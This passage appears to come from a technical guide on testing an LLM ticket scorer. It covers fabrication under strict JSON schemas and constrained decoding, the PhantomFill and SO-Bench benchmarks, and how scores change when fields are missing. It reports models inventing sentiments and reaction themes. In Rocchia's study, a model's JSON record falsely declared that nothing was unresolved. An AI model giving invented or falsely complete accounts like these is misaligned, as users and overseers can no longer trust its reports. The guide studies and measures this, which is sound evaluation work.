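Suppose the judge flags 50% of the reasons. In the human-labelled sample, it caught 40 of 50 fabrications (80%) and wrongly flagged 5% of the acceptable reasons. The corrected fabrication rate is (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 60%. The 80% is uncertain because it comes from only 50 examples. Its Wilson interval is 67% to 89%, and over that range the corrected rate falls from 73% to 54%. Labelling more examples by hand would narrow this range, but running the judge on thousands of extra tickets would not.

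The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds error that more test items cannot reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that in two applications the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also included variation between judge models and prompt wordings. If the fabrication rate for the reasons is 60% with one judge and 45% with another, the tester should report both figures and have people read the outputs where the judges disagree.

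## Testing whether the output format forces an invented answer

If the scorer invents a sentiment for 65% of the tickets that have no transcript, it may be because the form has a required sentiment field that can't be left blank, or the model may invent facts regardless of how it is asked. To find out which, the tester keeps the ticket and the question fixed and changes only the answer format.

| Format | Permitted sentiment | Honest answer without a transcript |
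|---|---|---|
| Prose | Anything, in a few sentences | "There is no transcript, so the customer's mood is unknown." |
| Schema with escape values | "positive", "neutral", "negative" or null | null |
| Schema with required fields and no escape | "positive", "neutral" or "negative" | There isn't one |

If the scorer fabricates an answer only in the last of the three formats, that format is the likely cause. If it fabricates in all three, a new schema won't be enough to fix the problem. Tickets with transcripts should go through the same three formats as a control.

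### How a schema can exclude every honest answer

Constrained decoding stops the model from breaking the schema, which can leave it without an honest answer. Suppose the scorer has reached the sentiment of the payroll ticket, whose transcript is missing, and treat each possible word as one token:

1. The model gives "unknown" a probability of 90%, "negative" 6%, "neutral" 3% and "positive" 1%.
2. The schema doesn't permit "unknown", so the software sets its probability to zero.
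3. The other three add up to 10%. The software divides each by that sum, which gives 60%, 30% and 10%.
4. The software picks one of the three, most often "negative", and the model goes on to the next field.

The resulting record is valid but omits the 90%. The model can't leave out a required key, write null where the schema permits only one of three words, or add a warning in an extra field. It can mention the problem only in the free-text reason, which the receiving program may discard.

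Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this procedure never makes a correct answer less likely, provided the schema permits that answer. If *P* is the probability of the correct answer without the constraint, and *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on are the shares of probability on permitted tokens at each step towards it, the probability with the constraint is

*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × …).

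*Z* is at most 1, so dividing by it never lowers the result. But if the schema excludes the correct answer, that answer's probability is zero. Nguyen and colleagues note that schemas usually allow the correct answer in practice, because a designer can restrict the form of an answer and let the field take any value. The payroll ticket is an exception, because its correct sentiment is null and the schema excludes null.

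### PhantomFill

Usman built the PhantomFill benchmark to measure this conflict between following a schema and abstaining. Its main inputs are 40 synthetic social-media posts on subjects such as health claims, city policy and consumer products. The model has to describe how people reacted to each post, but it sees only the post and its engagement counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, and none of the replies themselves. Any concrete claim about what people think is therefore invented, so ordinary code can score the JSON outputs.

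The strictest form requires a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. The middle form has the same purpose but adds "insufficient_evidence" to the fixed lists and allows null in the other fields. In a control version of each post, three replies support the same answer, so a concrete answer is correct.

Usman reports two main numbers:

- The **Coerced Fabrication Rate** is the share of outputs under the required-field schema that give concrete values for unanswerable fields.
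- The **Escape Utilization Rate** is 100% minus the fabrication rate under the schema with escape values.

The table gives the percentage of outputs that contain a fabrication. Each cell has 40 trials, except the two JSON cells for Opus, which have 53 each. Models are sorted by how often they fabricated in prose, lowest first.

| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
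| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

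GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. When answering in prose, it fabricated an answer in one of 40 trials and otherwise stated that the reply data was missing. It never fabricated when the format included escape values, but did so every time with required fields, for example by labelling opinion "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had not been given.

Haiku's fabrication count is zero because it refused to use the required form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill the fields honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. These replies are honest, but they violate the format. About half of Opus's other 14 outputs contained a fabrication.

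Refusals also complicate the Escape Utilization Rate, which is 100% minus the fabrication rate. A model that ignores the escape value and replies in prose therefore scores the same as one that uses it. The rate was 100% for GPT-5.5, 91% for Opus, 42% for Haiku and 10% for Sonnet. It was zero for six of the nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Gemma 4 26B avoided fabrication in 40% of its trials with the escape schema, although the abstract states that all nine open-weight models ignored the escape.

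### Customers nobody transcribed

PhantomFill's 20 untranscribed support tickets give a priority, a call length and a count of earlier contacts. The form asks for the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quote. GPT-5.5 again fabricated answers for all 20 tickets when the fields were required, and for none when it could answer in prose or use escape values.

An output counts as a fabrication if any of its unanswerable fields has a concrete value, so the 100% hides a large difference between fields:

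| Required field | Type | Fabricated by GPT-5.5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | One word from a fixed list | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 | 5% to 36% |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |

GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" in the quote field, so the abstract's statement that the model quotes customers it never heard is wrong for these tickets. The same output could contain an honest disclaimer in one field and an invented mood in another. This is the best evidence that the fixed list caused the fabrication, because the same model filled in both fields for the same ticket in the same response, and the fields differed only in whether they allowed an honest answer.

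For a company, the distinction matters less than it may seem. A dashboard that counts "frustrated" customers reads the sentiment and ignores the quote.

None of the three Claude models fabricated an answer on the tickets in any format. Haiku and Sonnet refused the required form every time and replied in prose. Opus returned JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman calls this a **structured refusal** and proposes it as a target for training. Unlike with a prose refusal, a program can read the status and send the ticket to a person, if it is written to handle that reply. Usman counts such replies as honest answers within the schema, but an object without the required fields breaks the schema. The ticket scorer's tester should therefore record a format violation and note that the refusal was readable. Under constrained decoding, Opus could not have written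 this object.

With the transcripts restored, all four commercial models filled every required field correctly on all 20 tickets. They therefore refused because the transcripts were missing rather than because of a general tendency to reject the form.

### How much of the fabrication the form causes

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, which is hard to dispute for GPT-5.5. The 95% interval for its fabrication rate is 0% to 13% when it answers in prose and 91% to 100% when it must fill in required fields, a gap too wide to be due to small samples.

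The other models fit the claim less well. The nine open-weight models already fabricated in 91% of their prose answers on average, so required fields could raise that average by at most nine points. Most of the increase came from Gemma 4 E4B, which rose from 65% to 100%, and Mistral 7B, which rose from 82% to 100%. Sonnet fabricated slightly less with required fields than in prose. Haiku fell from 55% to zero because it refused when given the impossible form. A company using one of the small open models would gain little from a better schema alone.

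In the required-field test, a model given a fixed list with no honest answer can only fabricate or break the format, so the Coerced Fabrication Rate mostly measures whether the model follows the format. A rate of 100% shows that GPT-5.5 always filled in the form, but readers need its prose answers to know that it could recognise the gap. Invented themes are stronger evidence of a fault in the model, because it could have written a disclaimer in the text field.

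The formats also differ in other ways that could affect the results. Usman scored the prose with a language model and the JSON with code. The model's verdicts matched those of a second judge in 93% of cases, with a kappa of 0.61, and it flagged no fabrications on the control posts. These results are good enough for separating 2% from 100%, but too weak to support much about a change from 98% to 90%. The schema with escape values also contains the words "insufficient_evidence", which may act as a hint that the evidence could be insufficient. To separate the effect of this hint from the effect of allowing an escape value, a tester could add a prose answer limited to the three sentiment words and a required-field schema with a sentence in the prompt about missing evidence.

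Usman added an instruction that forbade inferring sentiment and told the model to say explicitly when there was no reaction data. With required fields, GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models still fabricated every time. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to zero because it returned null everywhere, which the schema didn't allow. Opus mostly refused anyway. Each model had only ten trials, and ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. Usman contrasts this with prose output, where the instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%, but those figures come from an earlier version of the task. The results suggest that a company shouldn't rely on a prompt to prevent fabrication when the output format requires an answer.

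A more serious limit is that Usman ran the commercial models through their vendors' command-line programming tools, GPT-5.5 in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code. Both tools may add instructions that the tester can't see. Usman argues that these would reduce the measured effect but offers no evidence, and a hidden instruction to follow the user's format exactly would increase it. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes GPT-5.2 filling in an invoice form from empty input on the vendor's test page. The user couldn't reproduce this through the API. This is weak evidence because it is a single anecdote, but a tester should use the same interface as the production system.

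The main experiment also specified its schemas only in the prompt, without constrained decoding. Anthropic offers enforced schemas for both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, but Usman didn't test them. Enforcement would normally prevent Haiku's prose refusals, so its result of zero is little evidence of how a pipeline that enforces the schema would behave. In OpenAI's version, software can detect some refusals, but the guide describes these as refusals for safety reasons, with no guarantee of one when a transcript is missing.

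Finally, the inputs are synthetic and cover only two subjects. Sonnet fabricated the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials and the mood of a customer in none. Usman suggests that training may discourage inventing one person's words more strongly than summarising a crowd, and adds that the invention is more obvious in the ticket form because it requires a quote. Under either explanation, it would be unsafe to assume that one form's fabrication rate applies to another, so a company that uses both a claims form and a ticket form would have to test both.

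### When the model can abstain and doesn't

Usman repeated the test on five open models with constrained decoding. The models fabricated answers in 98% to 100% of trials when the grammar had no escape values. When it included them, the models fabricated answers in all 200 trials in the results table (203 according to the text). No output used an escape value for the sentiment, themes or quote. Twelve outputs used one for a fourth field, the level of controversy, after inventing values for other fields.

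The result shows that adding null to a schema doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Usman also infers that the models notice the escape option and decline to use it where using it would mean giving up an answer, but the counts can't establish that. "Insufficient evidence" may be a more likely continuation after the word "controversy" than after "sentiment". These five models had also fabricated in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so there were few honest answers for the grammar to suppress.

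Constrained decoding can even make abstention rarer when the schema permits it. Suppose that, without a constraint, the scorer starts its answer in one of these ways:

| Start of the answer | Without constraint | With constraint, null permitted |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell without the transcript" | 70% | 0% |
| null | 5% | 17% |
| "negative" | 15% | 50% |
| "neutral" | 10% | 33% |

Null becomes more likely, as the proof by Nguyen and colleagues requires. But the chance of any honest answer falls from 75% to 17%, because the software spreads the forbidden sentence's probability over all the permitted tokens. The proof doesn't cover this loss because it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as incorrect.

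Research on format restrictions long focused on questions that have an answer. In 2024, *Let Me Speak Freely?* reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. Later work found that the prompt contributed more to the loss than the decoder did. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained decoding on open models, using the same prompt and expected format, and found that the constraint generally helped. *The Format Tax*, published the same year, attributed an average loss of 3.9 points to asking for a format and 1.6 to enforcing it, but excluded the choice of software tools from its conclusions.

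*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested that excluded case. Small Qwen3 models had to pick one of ten tools for a user's request, or answer "None" if no tool fitted. Each of 200 requests appeared once with a suitable tool and once without. The prompt always offered "None". Lee first let the models write up to 256 tokens, then stopped them after one line, then added a grammar that also allowed "None". The table shows the change in correct abstentions, in percentage points.

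| Model and language | Stopping after one line | Adding the grammar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

The combined loss was clear in four of the six cases. But when a suitable tool existed, the models chose it more often in all six, by 10 to 63 points. The constraint made the models more likely to name a tool, which helps on answerable requests and hurts on the others.

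The Korean results for the smallest model show why the stop rule needs its own test. Cutting the answer short caused a 20-point drop and the grammar reversed almost all of it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have found no effect. Most of the recovered abstentions had previously been outputs with no readable answer. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the loss on an item grew steeply once about 48% of the model's probability was on forbidden tokens, which fits the arithmetic of the ticket example. The models are very small by current standards, and Lee used only one software stack.

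Larger and newer models use an escape more often, at least when they are told about it. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid and announced a penalty for choosing one anyway. GPT-5 still chose an invalid option in 11.6% of its usable responses and Claude Sonnet 5 in 20.7%. Not knowing the answer explains little of this, because the rates were still 10.2% and 19.4% on questions that each model had answered correctly in every earlier run.

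On questions it could normally solve, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option in 31.2% of cases when the prompt gave only the penalty, but in only 9.1% when the prompt also explained that there might be no valid option. Changing the size of the penalty had almost no effect. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, abstained in 89% of its usable responses, although only 77% of its responses were usable. PhantomFill's small models did far worse with their escape values. The two results don't contradict each other, because Kim and Jung let models reason before answering and a missing mathematical answer is easier to check than an unseen crowd, but they do make it unwise to dismiss every small model.

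No direct replication of PhantomFill appears to exist, but a related experiment on a newer model suggests that the form is not the main cause. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs of an AI agent's work. In each log, a narrow query had returned data, but the broader query needed to answer the user's last question had not. When asked directly, the model could identify the missing data in every log that passed the initial checks.

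With no further instruction, 73 of the 100 answers used the old data and didn't mention the gap. In another condition, the model had to add a JSON record after its answer, with a section that either listed unresolved items or declared that there were none. In that condition, 70 answers didn't mention the gap, and 70 records declared that nothing was unresolved. An earlier run produced 71 such declarations. With a simpler JSON record that lacked this section, 78 answers didn't mention the gap. When the prompt included "Be honest in your response" instead of a request for a JSON record, the number fell to 9, though most answers in that condition still relied on the old data.

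A judge found that the record mentioned the gap in all 30 cases where the prose did, and in none of the 70 where the prose didn't. The form had a field for reporting the gap, and the model usually put a false statement there, but the prose had already omitted the gap. This doesn't refute the GPT-5.5 result. Rocchia's model wrote its prose first and may have copied it into the record, whereas PhantomFill's models had only the form. Rocchia's experiment also covers only one model, run in Codex at low reasoning effort. Still, a "missing_data" field in the ticket scorer can be wrong and needs checking like any other.

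Escape values can also lead models to abstain on questions they could answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examined answerable questions on which models had chosen "Unknown". It estimated that in one format, 32% to 41% of these abstentions were caused by the presence of the option rather than a lack of knowledge. A company that adds an escape value can therefore expect its model to abstain on some complete tickets.

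### When a benchmark rewards the invented value

Whether a filled field counts as success depends on the scoring. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, a benchmark from Apple, tested how well models turn images such as menus, charts and app screens into JSON. The benchmark has about 1,800 pairs of images and schemas. Its prompt tells the model what to write when the image doesn't contain the value of a required field:

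- Use the schema's own default value if it has one.
- For a fixed list, use the first permitted value.
- For a number, use 0, or the nearest value that the schema allows.
- For a true-or-false field, use false.
- For text, use "#".
- For a date, use 1970-01-01.

The model may write null only if the schema explicitly permits it. Feng and colleagues applied the same rules when they made the reference answers, so the expected placeholder counts as correct.

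When the payroll ticket's transcript is missing, these rules give an urgency of 1, the lowest permitted number, a sentiment of "positive", the first word on the list, and a reason of "#". The company's software would then put an urgent ticket from an unhappy customer at the back of the queue.

The prompt also tells models never to hallucinate. The rules keep outputs valid and make the correct answer predictable, so code can score it. A program that knows the convention can recognise "#" and perhaps 1970-01-01 as blanks, but not "positive", 0 or false, because these are also ordinary values, like the -1 in Google's training data.

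Feng and colleagues used similar scoring to train a small model. An output that isn't valid JSON gets −0.1. Any other output gets the square of the share of fields it has right, multiplied by 0.8 if it breaks the schema. If the reference answer for the payroll ticket contains the three placeholders, the rewards are:

| Output | SO-Bench reward | PhantomFill's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "positive", "#" | 1.0 | Fabrication |
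| null, null, "#" | 0.8 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.09 | No fabrication, but breaks the schema |
| A sentence saying the transcript is missing | −0.1 | No fabrication, but breaks the schema |

The order is almost the reverse of the one the company wants. Usman suspects that developers train models to treat the schema as a hard rule and abstention as a preference, and this reward is an example of such an incentive. Apple used it on an internal model with 3 billion parameters, so it isn't evidence about how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5. The reward raised that model's share of valid outputs from 58.7% to 72.0%, but its field accuracy only from 45.6% to 47.1%. Nobody has tested whether the training also made the model more likely to invent a value when the prompt contains no default rules.

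The placeholders may also affect comparisons between interfaces. On a subset of SO-Bench, all six commercial models got more fields right with the detailed prompt than with the vendor's structured-output mode, by 1.7 to 5.1 points. Feng and colleagues suggest that enforcing a schema may constrain the content. If the runs in structured-output mode didn't include the default rules, some of the gap could instead come from missing placeholders. A company choosing a model by its score on such a benchmark should first check what the reference answers contain where the input had no evidence, and rescore those fields separately.

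## Interpreting changes in a numerical score

If the scorer labels the payroll customer "negative" without the transcript, the tester can check the remaining fields for evidence, find none and record a fabrication. An urgency score of 6 is harder to judge because it isn't a true-or-false claim about the customer. The scorer could have reached 6 by treating the query as routine, or by treating it as an emergency and then lowering the score to allow for uncertainty.

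Two graders can give the same score while disagreeing about whether the answer is correct. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models marked essays from a mock Thai bar examination, each out of 10. Under the marking rules, a wrong final answer with good reasoning earns 2 to 4 points and a correct one with somewhat acceptable reasoning earns 2 to 5, so either can receive a 4. One essay got a 4 from an examiner, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the examiner thought the final answer was wrong and both models marked it as correct. The disagreement was visible only because the models also had to name a marking category and the examiner had written a comment.

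A numerical score can also depend on a guess about a missing fact without showing it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10 with a fixed formula that combines eight judgements, such as whether an attacker needs an account. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a report that doesn't state who calls the faulty function, so a reader can't tell where an attack could come from. The official label was based on one assumption about this, and some models' answers were based on the opposite one. Changing one judgement on this report moved the score by up to 1.4 points, which can be enough to change the severity level.

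Low scores deserve particular suspicion. Feng, Li and Zhang point out that one plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires evidence that no worse route exists. Scoring the payroll ticket's urgency as 2 without its transcript therefore assumes that the customer said nothing urgent on the phone.

To expose such assumptions, the tester can ask for the components of the score in a separate diagnostic run. For the ticket, these might be whether there is a deadline and how many people the fault affects, with "unknown" allowed for each. If the scorer returns "unknown" for both and an urgency of 2, it has treated the missing information as a sign of low urgency. Asking for components may change the score, so the result is only a clue to how the scorer reached its number in the ordinary run.

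### Why a score may stay the same

Suppose a ticket scores 7 both with its account type, "business", and without it. This result has four likely explanations, each with its own follow-up test.

| Explanation | What the scorer does | Follow-up test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant field | Finds the same information in another field | Remove the likely substitute as well | The score changes only when both are gone |
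| Ignored field | Doesn't use the account type | Change the value to "free" | The score is the same for every value |
| Silently assumed value | Treats the customer as a business | Read the stated reason, and compare with the scores for each explicit value | The score without the field follows the score for "business" |
| Fixed default | Gives incomplete tickets a standard score | Compare the distributions of scores with and without the field | Scores bunch at one number only when the field is missing |

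Changing the value is a good place to start because it takes only one extra run per ticket. If the score changes, the scorer does use the field, and the tester can turn to the other three explanations. If it doesn't, the tester should try other tickets before concluding that the scorer ignores the field, because the account type shouldn't matter on some tickets, such as the payroll one. The new value also has to fit the rest of the record. If the fault is described as fixed in the transcript but urgent in the message, the run tests how the scorer handles a contradiction.

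*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested for bias in emergency triage by giving each patient's record 12 combinations of sex and race and keeping everything else the same. Triage levels run from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). GPT-4o mini, now an old model, gave an average level of 3.05 when the patients were described as white men and 2.38 when the same patients were described as Native Hawaiian women. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect of sex or race. Deleting the two fields would have been a less clear test, because a model that uses race may assume one when the record gives none, and its score may then barely change.

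The same comparison can show which value the scorer silently assumes when one is missing. Suppose the average urgency on 40 tickets is 6.8 when the account type is "business", 4.2 when it is "free" and 6.7 when it is missing. The scorer is probably treating unknown customers as businesses. If the average with the type missing were 5.5 instead, you would need the individual scores to tell whether the scorer was giving every ticket an intermediate score or assuming "business" on half of them and "free" on the other half.

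The stated reason is a weaker test. A reason such as "standard account assumed" is useful when it appears, but its absence proves little. The ticket scorer also writes the urgency before the reason, so unless the model reasons before it answers, it writes the reason after the number is fixed. Telling the model not to make assumptions doesn't solve the problem either. The prompt in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) forbids assuming anything that the input doesn't state and then asks for a level from 1 to 5, but a 3 on its own doesn't show whether the model obeyed.

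To check for a fixed default, the tester also needs the distribution of scores for complete tickets, because some models bunch their scores whatever the input. In the Thai study, Claude Haiku 4.5 could use any half point from 0 to 10, but it gave either 3.5 or 7.5 to each of the 15 essays that every examiner had marked. Its average over all 150 essays was 5.03, though it hardly ever gave a 5. With a scorer like this, removing a field will usually appear to have no effect, but will occasionally move the score by four points.

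More than one explanation can be true at once. A scorer may use an account type taken from the message on some tickets and an assumed one on the rest, so the tester should run the follow-ups on each ticket and count how many tickets give each result.

### Measuring the change

When scores do move, one average isn't enough to describe what happened. For each ticket, let *s* be the score on complete input and *m* the score with the field missing, both averaged over several runs. Four measures are useful:

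- The **signed change** is *m* − *s*. It is positive when the score rises.
- The **absolute change** is the size of the difference, |*m* − *s*|, whatever its direction.
- The **rank change** is the number of places a ticket moves when the tickets are in order of urgency.
- A **flipped decision** is a ticket whose two scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold, such as the 7 at which the company alerts its staff.

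Suppose that removing the transcript raises the score by 2 on 50 tickets and lowers it by 1.8 on another 50. The mean signed change is (50 × 2 − 50 × 1.8) / 100 = +0.1, which looks like nothing. The mean absolute change is (50 × 2 + 50 × 1.8) / 100 = 1.9, a large shift on a scale of 1 to 10. The consequences depend on where the tickets started:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tickets that rise | 5.6 → 7.6 | 2.0 → 4.0 | 8.0 → 10.0 |
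| 50 tickets that fall | 8.0 → 6.2 | 5.0 → 3.2 | 4.0 → 2.2 |
| Mean signed change | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Mean absolute change | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Order of the two groups | Reversed | Reversed | Unchanged |
| Flipped decisions | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In case 1, the company alerts its staff to 50 tickets both before and after the removal, so the number of alerts looks normal, but none of the tickets are the same. If the complete-input scores were right, the scorer now misses 50 urgent tickets and raises 50 false alarms. With the losses used earlier, 20 for a missed ticket and 1 for a false alarm, the total loss is 1,050. Case 2 causes no loss if staff act only on alerts, but it matters if they work through the queue from the top. Case 3 exaggerates existing differences and changes no decision.

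The tester should count flips in each direction separately and break the signed change down by starting score. A score that starts at 10 can only fall and one that starts at 1 can only rise, so a sample of mostly urgent tickets will tend to show a fall.

The absolute change needs a baseline because random variation alone makes it positive. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three models mark the 15 shared essays three more times at temperature 0, the least random setting. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same or almost the same scores each time, but the standard deviation of GPT-5.4 Pro's scores for the same essay averaged 0.39 points. If that variation is roughly normal, two of its runs on the same complete essay would differ by about 0.4 points on average. The tester should compare the absolute change with the difference between two sets of runs on complete inputs, using the paired intervals described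 earlier.

None of these measures shows whether the new score is better or worse than the old one, because they compare the scorer's outputs only with each other. If the scorer first rated a ticket too high, a fall of two points may be an improvement. Checking this requires a measure such as signed error, which compares each score with the correct one.

### Marking essays without the rules

The Thai study also tested graders with part of their instructions missing. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro marked the 15 shared essays, which five participants wrote in answer to three questions. The models normally received the question, the official marking regulation, the examiners' own answer and the participant's essay. Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld the regulation in one test and the examiners' answer in another.

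They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

| What the three models received | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.77 |
| No regulation | 0.57 |
| No examiners' answer | 0.47 |

One score changed by 3.5 points when the examiners' answer was missing. Agreement in this condition was about 0.5 to 0.6 according to the paper's text, but 0.47 according to its table.

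The falls in score are probably real, but their size is uncertain. Repeated marking with all the inputs present gave scores between 0.76 and 0.82, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain a drop to 0.57. The choice of essays is a bigger source of uncertainty. The 95% interval for the score of 0.77 is 0.54 to 0.91, and the paper gives no interval for either fall. Because the models marked the same essays each time, a paired bootstrap over the essays would have given an interval for each fall.

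A fall in agreement shows that the graders relied on the missing document to reach similar scores. It doesn't show how many scores were wrong. High agreement wouldn't show that the scores were right either, because graders can agree by making the same mistake. On the essay that got a 4 from an examiner and two models, all three models accepted the final answer as correct, although two examiners judged it wrong.

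Other essays had no single right mark. In three of them, the participant reached the correct conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law, and the regulation doesn't specify how many marks to deduct for that omission. One examiner gave these essays 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the higher range, and none consistently gave the low marks. Because this agreement reflects a shared preference for one defensible reading, testers can't treat the 22 models as independent evidence of accuracy.

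The three essays also explain why the human examiners reached a lower agreement (0.36) than the models that lacked the official answer (0.47), even though the examiners had every document. With those essays excluded and full information for everyone, agreement is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

The average score GPT-5.4 Pro gave rose by 0.87 points when it had no regulation. The examination qualifies people to practise law, so a mark that is too high can pass someone who should fail. In a support queue, erring high might instead be the cautious response to missing information. The pass mark for three questions is 15 out of 30. If the rise applied equally to each question, it would add 2.6 points to the total, and a candidate who deserved 12.5 would pass with 15.1. The average student scored 12.04.

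The cause of the rise isn't known. The model may score generously by default when it has no rules to apply, rather than because it has judged the risk. The standard prompt required a score and offered no way to decline, so a reader couldn't tell from the score alone that the rules were missing.

The ticket scorer could have a similar fault if the code that builds its prompt dropped the description of the urgency scale. Unlike a missing transcript, this would affect every ticket. A rise of 0.87 in the average score would then be a useful warning, because random gaps in individual tickets rarely shift scores across the whole queue in one direction.

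### Triage and vulnerability scores

No published study appears to remove named fields one at a time from emergency-triage records and report the signed change in a language model's score. Researchers often exclude incomplete records. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), for example, kept only emergency visits with a value in every triage field. This makes the models easier to compare, but the results can't show how they would handle a record with no temperature. *CRS-Triage* (2026) warns that users may then trust predictions from incomplete records as much as those from more complete ones.

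Lee and colleagues included naturally incomplete records in their test set. Such records are closer to hospital practice, but they can't isolate the effect of a missing field, because the gaps may themselves be informative.

The closest experiment, in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), removes parts of a conversation. The researchers asked six models for a triage level at five points in each of 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient. The first four turns contain the patient's main complaint, and later turns add the medical history and vital signs. Deleting the first four turns changed agreement with the correct level, measured by weighted kappa, by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first of the five points. Deleting stretches of the later turns barely changed it.

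The clinicians' results suggest that the later turns weren't redundant. Three clinicians, who could wait for more of the conversation before choosing a level, reached a kappa of 0.89 to 0.94 on a sample of 50 conversations. The best model could also wait, and reached 0.295. The clinicians tended to wait longer than the models, presumably because they found the later turns useful. But they didn't have to choose a level after the first four turns, so the comparison can't show how much the later turns added.

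The later turns did affect the models, even though agreement stayed nearly constant. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell by a factor of roughly two to six over the conversation. Nearly constant agreement can also hide individual changes that cancel out, just as a mean signed change of +0.1 can. Counting the patients whose level changed after each deletion would help show whether this happened.

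The scores may also have changed little when evidence was removed because the models already placed most patients near the middle of the scale. They gave mostly 2s and 3s, although the test contained similar numbers of patients at all five levels, and they agreed with one another more than with the correct labels.

A search found no study that tested how language models score vulnerabilities when input fields are removed. *From Description to Score* (2025) tested models on more than 31,000 published vulnerabilities after filtering out entries with missing data. Feng, Li and Zhang studied whether models rated severity too high or too low on 240 reports that outside researchers had sent to software vendors. Across 30 combinations of model and prompt, the share of reports rated too high ranged from 45% to 91%. With one worked example in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25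 low-severity reports. The eight models are now old, and the newest is DeepSeek-R1.

One proposed cause is that models read missing information as the worst case. The evidence for this comes mainly from close reading of individual reports. Researchers usually earn more for reporting a severe flaw, so they tend to describe what an attacker could do in alarming terms, and this language could instead explain the higher scores. For example, a newer model scored a report 6.1 after inferring an account takeover that the report never claimed. The score fell to 4.2 after the experimenters rewrote the report to separate the researcher's claims from the observed effects.

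A removal test could distinguish the two causes. The tester would take reports stating that only a logged-in administrator can exploit the flaw, delete that statement and leave the rest of the text unchanged. If the scores rose, the missing statement would be the cause, because the alarming language would be the same in both versions.

Feng, Li and Zhang argue that random errors do less harm to a triage queue than a consistent upward bias, which reorders it. Whether a bias reorders the queue depends on how evenly it raises the scores. Adding one point to every score would leave the order intact, while random errors of two points would change it. The bias in their test does harm because it raises the scores of low-severity reports more than those of serious ones, so the two mix in the queue.

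### Redacted health text

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, measured the effect of missing words on three tasks: classifying the sentiment of short posts, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and answering questions about clinical notes. Joshi removed randomly chosen nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in a text. For comparison, Joshi added typing errors or replaced words with others that sound the same. Joshi tested a GPT model and a Llama model on all three tasks, and BlueBERT, an older medical model, on the two classification tasks, for a total of eight pairs of model and task, each at three levels of damage.

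| Type of damage | Improved | Stable | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

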